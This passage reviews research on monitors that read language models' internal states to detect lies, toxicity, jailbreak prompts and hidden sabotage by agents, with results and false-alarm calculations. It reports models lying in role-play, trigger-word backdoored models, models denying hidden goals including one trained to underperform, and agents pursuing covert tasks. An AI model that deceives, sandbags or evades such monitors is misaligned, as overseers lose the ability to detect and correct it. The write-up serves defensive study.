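Yang and colleagues measured how far each answer's internal state lay along three directions at every layer. The first direction separates true from false statements, and the second separates instructions to be honest from instructions to lie. The third separates successful lies from failed ones, in which the model answers truthfully despite being told to lie. A simple classifier used these positions to sort answers into honest answers, successful lies and failed lies. It was right 90 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On system prompts it had not seen, it was right 77 percent of the time.

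Part of this success comes from recognising the instruction. Failed lies stayed close to successful ones along the second direction, so that direction shows what the prompt asked for, whether or not the model complied. An operator who wrote the prompt would already know this. The classifier also takes states as input, so its accuracy doesn't show that updates would add anything.

The role-play experiments are closer to the situations a monitor would face, because the prompts never tell the model to lie. In one, the model plays a Volkswagen salesperson who must do whatever it takes to make a sale. When a customer asks whether the company's rigged emissions test was an accident, the model says it was. In other scenarios, the prompt itself includes a fact, which the model has an incentive to hide. Models sometimes answered truthfully in these roles, so the researchers could compare lies and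 honest answers in the same kind of role.

The true–false direction also rotated in role-play. A classifier trained on role-play was right 82 percent of the time on new role-play answers. One trained on instructed lies was right 90 percent of the time on instructed lies but only 68 percent of the time on role-play. Some of what it learned carried over, but a monitor trained on instructed lies would lose much of its accuracy on lies that serve a goal.

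### A measure of conflict

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) looks for signs of conflict between what a model has learned and what it outputs. Nyoma trained one GPT-2 model to answer questions wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger word and correctly otherwise. A second model learned only the wrong answers. Because both models give the same wrong answers, a signal that is stronger in the first should reflect the correct answers it also learned.

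The main measure, residual rank, describes how widely the states of a prompt's tokens spread within a layer. A singular value gives the amount of spread along one direction, and

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

Nyoma averages this over the layers, so the result measures variation across tokens at each depth rather than change from layer to layer.

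In GPT-2 small, residual rank was 0.165 for lies and 0.077 for the second model's wrong answers. In GPT-2 medium, the figures were 0.178 and 0.078. But the lying prompts were longer, because only they contained the trigger word, and length affects the measure directly. If all singular values are equal, a 10-token prompt has a residual rank of 0.2 and a 12-token prompt has 0.33. Prompts of 8 tokens or fewer always score 0.

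Nyoma also tested three ordinary models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which gave false answers after an instruction such as "in this story, X is wrong". Residual rank was higher for the false answer than for the honest one on every fact tested (18 of 18, 40 of 40 and 34 of 34). In the smallest model, the difference remained after the honest prompts were padded to the same length with a repeated filler word. However, this padding did not match the variety of words that a role-play instruction adds. The instructions also asked for false answers as part of a fictional story, which is a harmless reason to say something false.

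A bluffing game provides better evidence. The model had to invent a lie and make the user believe it, while the comparison prompt asked it to help a teammate. The two prompts were nearly equal in length, and residual rank was higher for the lie on all 24 facts in one model and all 11 in another. The difference remained when the model was told to make the lie sound natural, although that instruction also made the prompt longer.

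Nyoma acknowledges that residual rank can fail to distinguish lying from uncertainty. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, it averaged 0.208 for made-up answers and 0.176 for honest ones. In the two larger models, lies scored higher than made-up answers. The fact-by-fact counts also compare a lie with an honest answer about the same fact, a comparison a monitor usually can't make. The experiments provide little evidence about sycophancy, because social pressure changed Qwen's answer on only 1 of 27 facts it could state correctly.

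A second measure in the paper does follow change across depth, by counting how many different tokens the logit lens ranks first in the upper layers. In GPT-2 small, this count separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.92, and lies from the second model's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.97. Nyoma reports the count only for this 117-million-parameter model. The top token can also keep switching when two candidates have nearly equal scores, so the count needs testing on honest but uncertain answers.

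### Step size and turning

Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*, measures the path through the layers itself. Like its sequel, *Curved Inference II*, it measures a step by the change in the output scores:

salience = length of (unembedding matrix × layer update)

Curvature measures how sharply the path turns, using the same definition of length. Manson tested Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B on 20 sets of five prompts, comparing neutral sentences with versions that carried more emotional, moral or other weight. For example, "practice your delivery repeatedly" became "practice your delivery nervously" or "desperately".

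The paths differed after the changed word, but the average effects were small. In Llama, no version raised average curvature by more than 1 percent above its neutral value. Manson also tested whether stronger words changed the path more than moderate ones. Stronger words changed it significantly more only when they were positive words in Llama, with p-values of 0.006 for curvature and 0.016 for salience. These were two of eight comparisons, and only the curvature result remains significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, by a narrow margin.

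Manson suggests that spikes in curvature could warn of risky output, but did not test lying or measure the models' behavior. The experiment also did not include rewordings that kept the meaning the same. Any unexpected word might bend the path as much as an emotional one.

### Toxic language

Classifiers trained on layer updates have done better at detecting toxic language. The table adds a linear static probe to Damirchi and colleagues' comparison of states and updates on ToxiGen, a benchmark of implicit hate speech. The figures are accuracy in percent.

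| Model | Static probe | LSTM on states | LSTM on updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6 | 82.0 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.6 | 83.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.2 | 81.9 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |

The update reader beat the static probe in every model, by 19 points in Qwen3 32B. But the same LSTM gained 18 of those points when trained on states instead. As with wrong answers, most of the improvement didn't come from the updates. Llama was the only exception, with the updates supplying about half of the gain.

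Toxicity is also easier to monitor than lying because it is a property of the text, whereas a lie and an honest answer can consist of the same words. A classifier that reads only the text could detect toxicity, so such a classifier would be the natural comparison for an internal monitor.

### Jailbreaks

The entropy "trajectories" in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) run across the words of a prompt at a fixed layer, not from layer to layer. The researchers use the logit lens to calculate entropy, the uncertainty of the next-token prediction, at each position. In two of three models, their best measure is the share of steps at which entropy falls. If entropy goes from 5 to 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, it falls at three of four steps, so the measure is 0.75. In Gemma 7B, harmful prompts tended to show rising entropy, so the measure counts rises for that model.

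This measure, taken about 69 percent of the way through the network, separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of 0.941 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 0.759 in Gemma. When harmless prompts written to resemble harmful requests replaced the ordinary ones, the AUROC fell to 0.348 in Llama, 0.347 in Qwen and 0.436 in Gemma. Values below 0.5 mean the harmless lookalikes scored higher than the harmful prompts more often than not.

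Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. They did not check whether any prompt made a model comply, so the results concern harmful requests rather than successful jailbreaks. They leave comparisons with prompt length and static probes to future work.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) looked at the state after each layer and at the attention part of each layer's update. They trained a separate classifier for each layer, so their method doesn't measure how the state or the attention updates change with depth. The classifiers distinguished jailbreak prompts from harmless ones at early layers in most of the eight models tested.

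They then tried to stop jailbreaks in a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. Whenever a layer's classifier gave a prompt more than a 70 percent chance of being a jailbreak, the model skipped that layer. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. Skipping only the attention outputs blocked 61 jailbreaks and left 92 harmless answers intact.

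Garbled or cut-off text counted as a successful block, and skipping layers can produce such text whether or not those layers have anything to do with jailbreaks. The experiment needed a comparison in which the model skipped the same number of randomly chosen layers. The good results on harmless prompts don't rule out the possibility that skipping layers simply garbled the text, because the classifiers would rarely have triggered skipping on those prompts.

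### Static probes for sabotage

Static probes are a strong baseline for update-based signals. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false. The probes read states at six layers, spread from 30 to 90 percent of the way through the network.

The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that use tools to complete a task. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to carry out a hidden task that the user had not asked for. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer themselves. The score was the difference between the probe's output for "No" and its output for "Yes".

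The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tests and 0.980 on the BashArena tests. The best monitors that read the agent's actions as text, but not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. These differences matter more at strict thresholds. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps by the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 than a text monitor did.

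The probes also detected some lies that no reader could find in the text. Eight models had each learned a hidden goal and learned to deny it. Each model falsely denied its own goal and truthfully denied goals it did not have. The probe's AUROC for telling the false denials from the true ones was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, but only 0.63 for one trained to underperform at maths. The researchers give evidence that this model may not have "believed" it had the goal. A simpler score compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie. It did about as well overall, with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

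These results leave open whether change across depth matters. One of the probes can combine information from all six layers, so it could learn to use the differences between them. A direct test would be to train the same probe once on states and once on updates, using the same conversations. The researchers have released their data, so this test is possible.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also describe the probes that developers have built for production systems. Some pool states over many tokens, and others join the states from several layers. These probes read states, but laboratories might also use updates to monitor frontier models. The update-based results on lying and toxicity come from much smaller models, with at most 32 billion parameters.

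### Why most alarms could be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is unsafe, and a detector catches 80 percent of unsafe cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. Out of 100,000 cases, it would catch 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Of its 5,075 alarms, 80 would be correct, or about 1.6 percent.

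Even if the detector caught all 100 unsafe cases, only 2 percent of its alarms would be right. To make half its alarms right while catching 80 percent of unsafe cases, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.08 percent. AUROC doesn't show whether a detector can do this, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce far too many false alarms.

The sabotage probes face the same problem. On one model with a hidden goal, a probe caught 94 percent of false denials and wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest ones. If 1 denial in 1,000 were false, 4.5 percent of the probe's alarms would be correct. False alarms also accumulate when an agent takes many steps. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate at each step and independent errors, a harmless 50-step run has about a 40 percent chance of triggering at least one alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge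 that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter. In the original example, a slower and more expensive monitor would need to check only about 5 percent of cases. If this second monitor had the same error rates as the first and made its errors independently, it would flag 64 unsafe cases and 250 safe ones, so about 20 percent of its alarms would be right. Real monitors often make mistakes on the same cases, which would reduce the benefit.

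### What a monitor would need to show

A monitor has to judge an answer without seeing an honest version of it. Nyoma's paired comparisons don't meet this condition, and neither does rotation, which requires averages over many true and false statements. The monitor also needs a threshold chosen before the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure false alarms.

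A detector should also not raise an alarm when a model has a harmless reason to say something it represents as false. A test of this could include fiction and perspective-taking, such as asking what Ptolemy would have said about whether the Sun orbits the Earth. It also needs honest mistakes, uncertain answers and harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. Each group should be large, because measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.08 percent takes thousands of harmless examples. At that rate, 1,000 examples would produce less than one false alarm on average.

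Tests of lie detection should include some lies that nobody instructed the model to tell. Yang and colleagues' role-play test shows how much accuracy can fall even when a monitor moves from one kind of prompted lie to another. Tests for sycophancy should compare cases where the user is wrong with cases where the user is right, so that a monitor can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

Training can change the signals that internal monitors measure, so developers would have to repeat these tests on each new version of a model. At the same false-alarm rate, an update-based monitor would also need to catch unsafe cases that a static probe and a text monitor miss.
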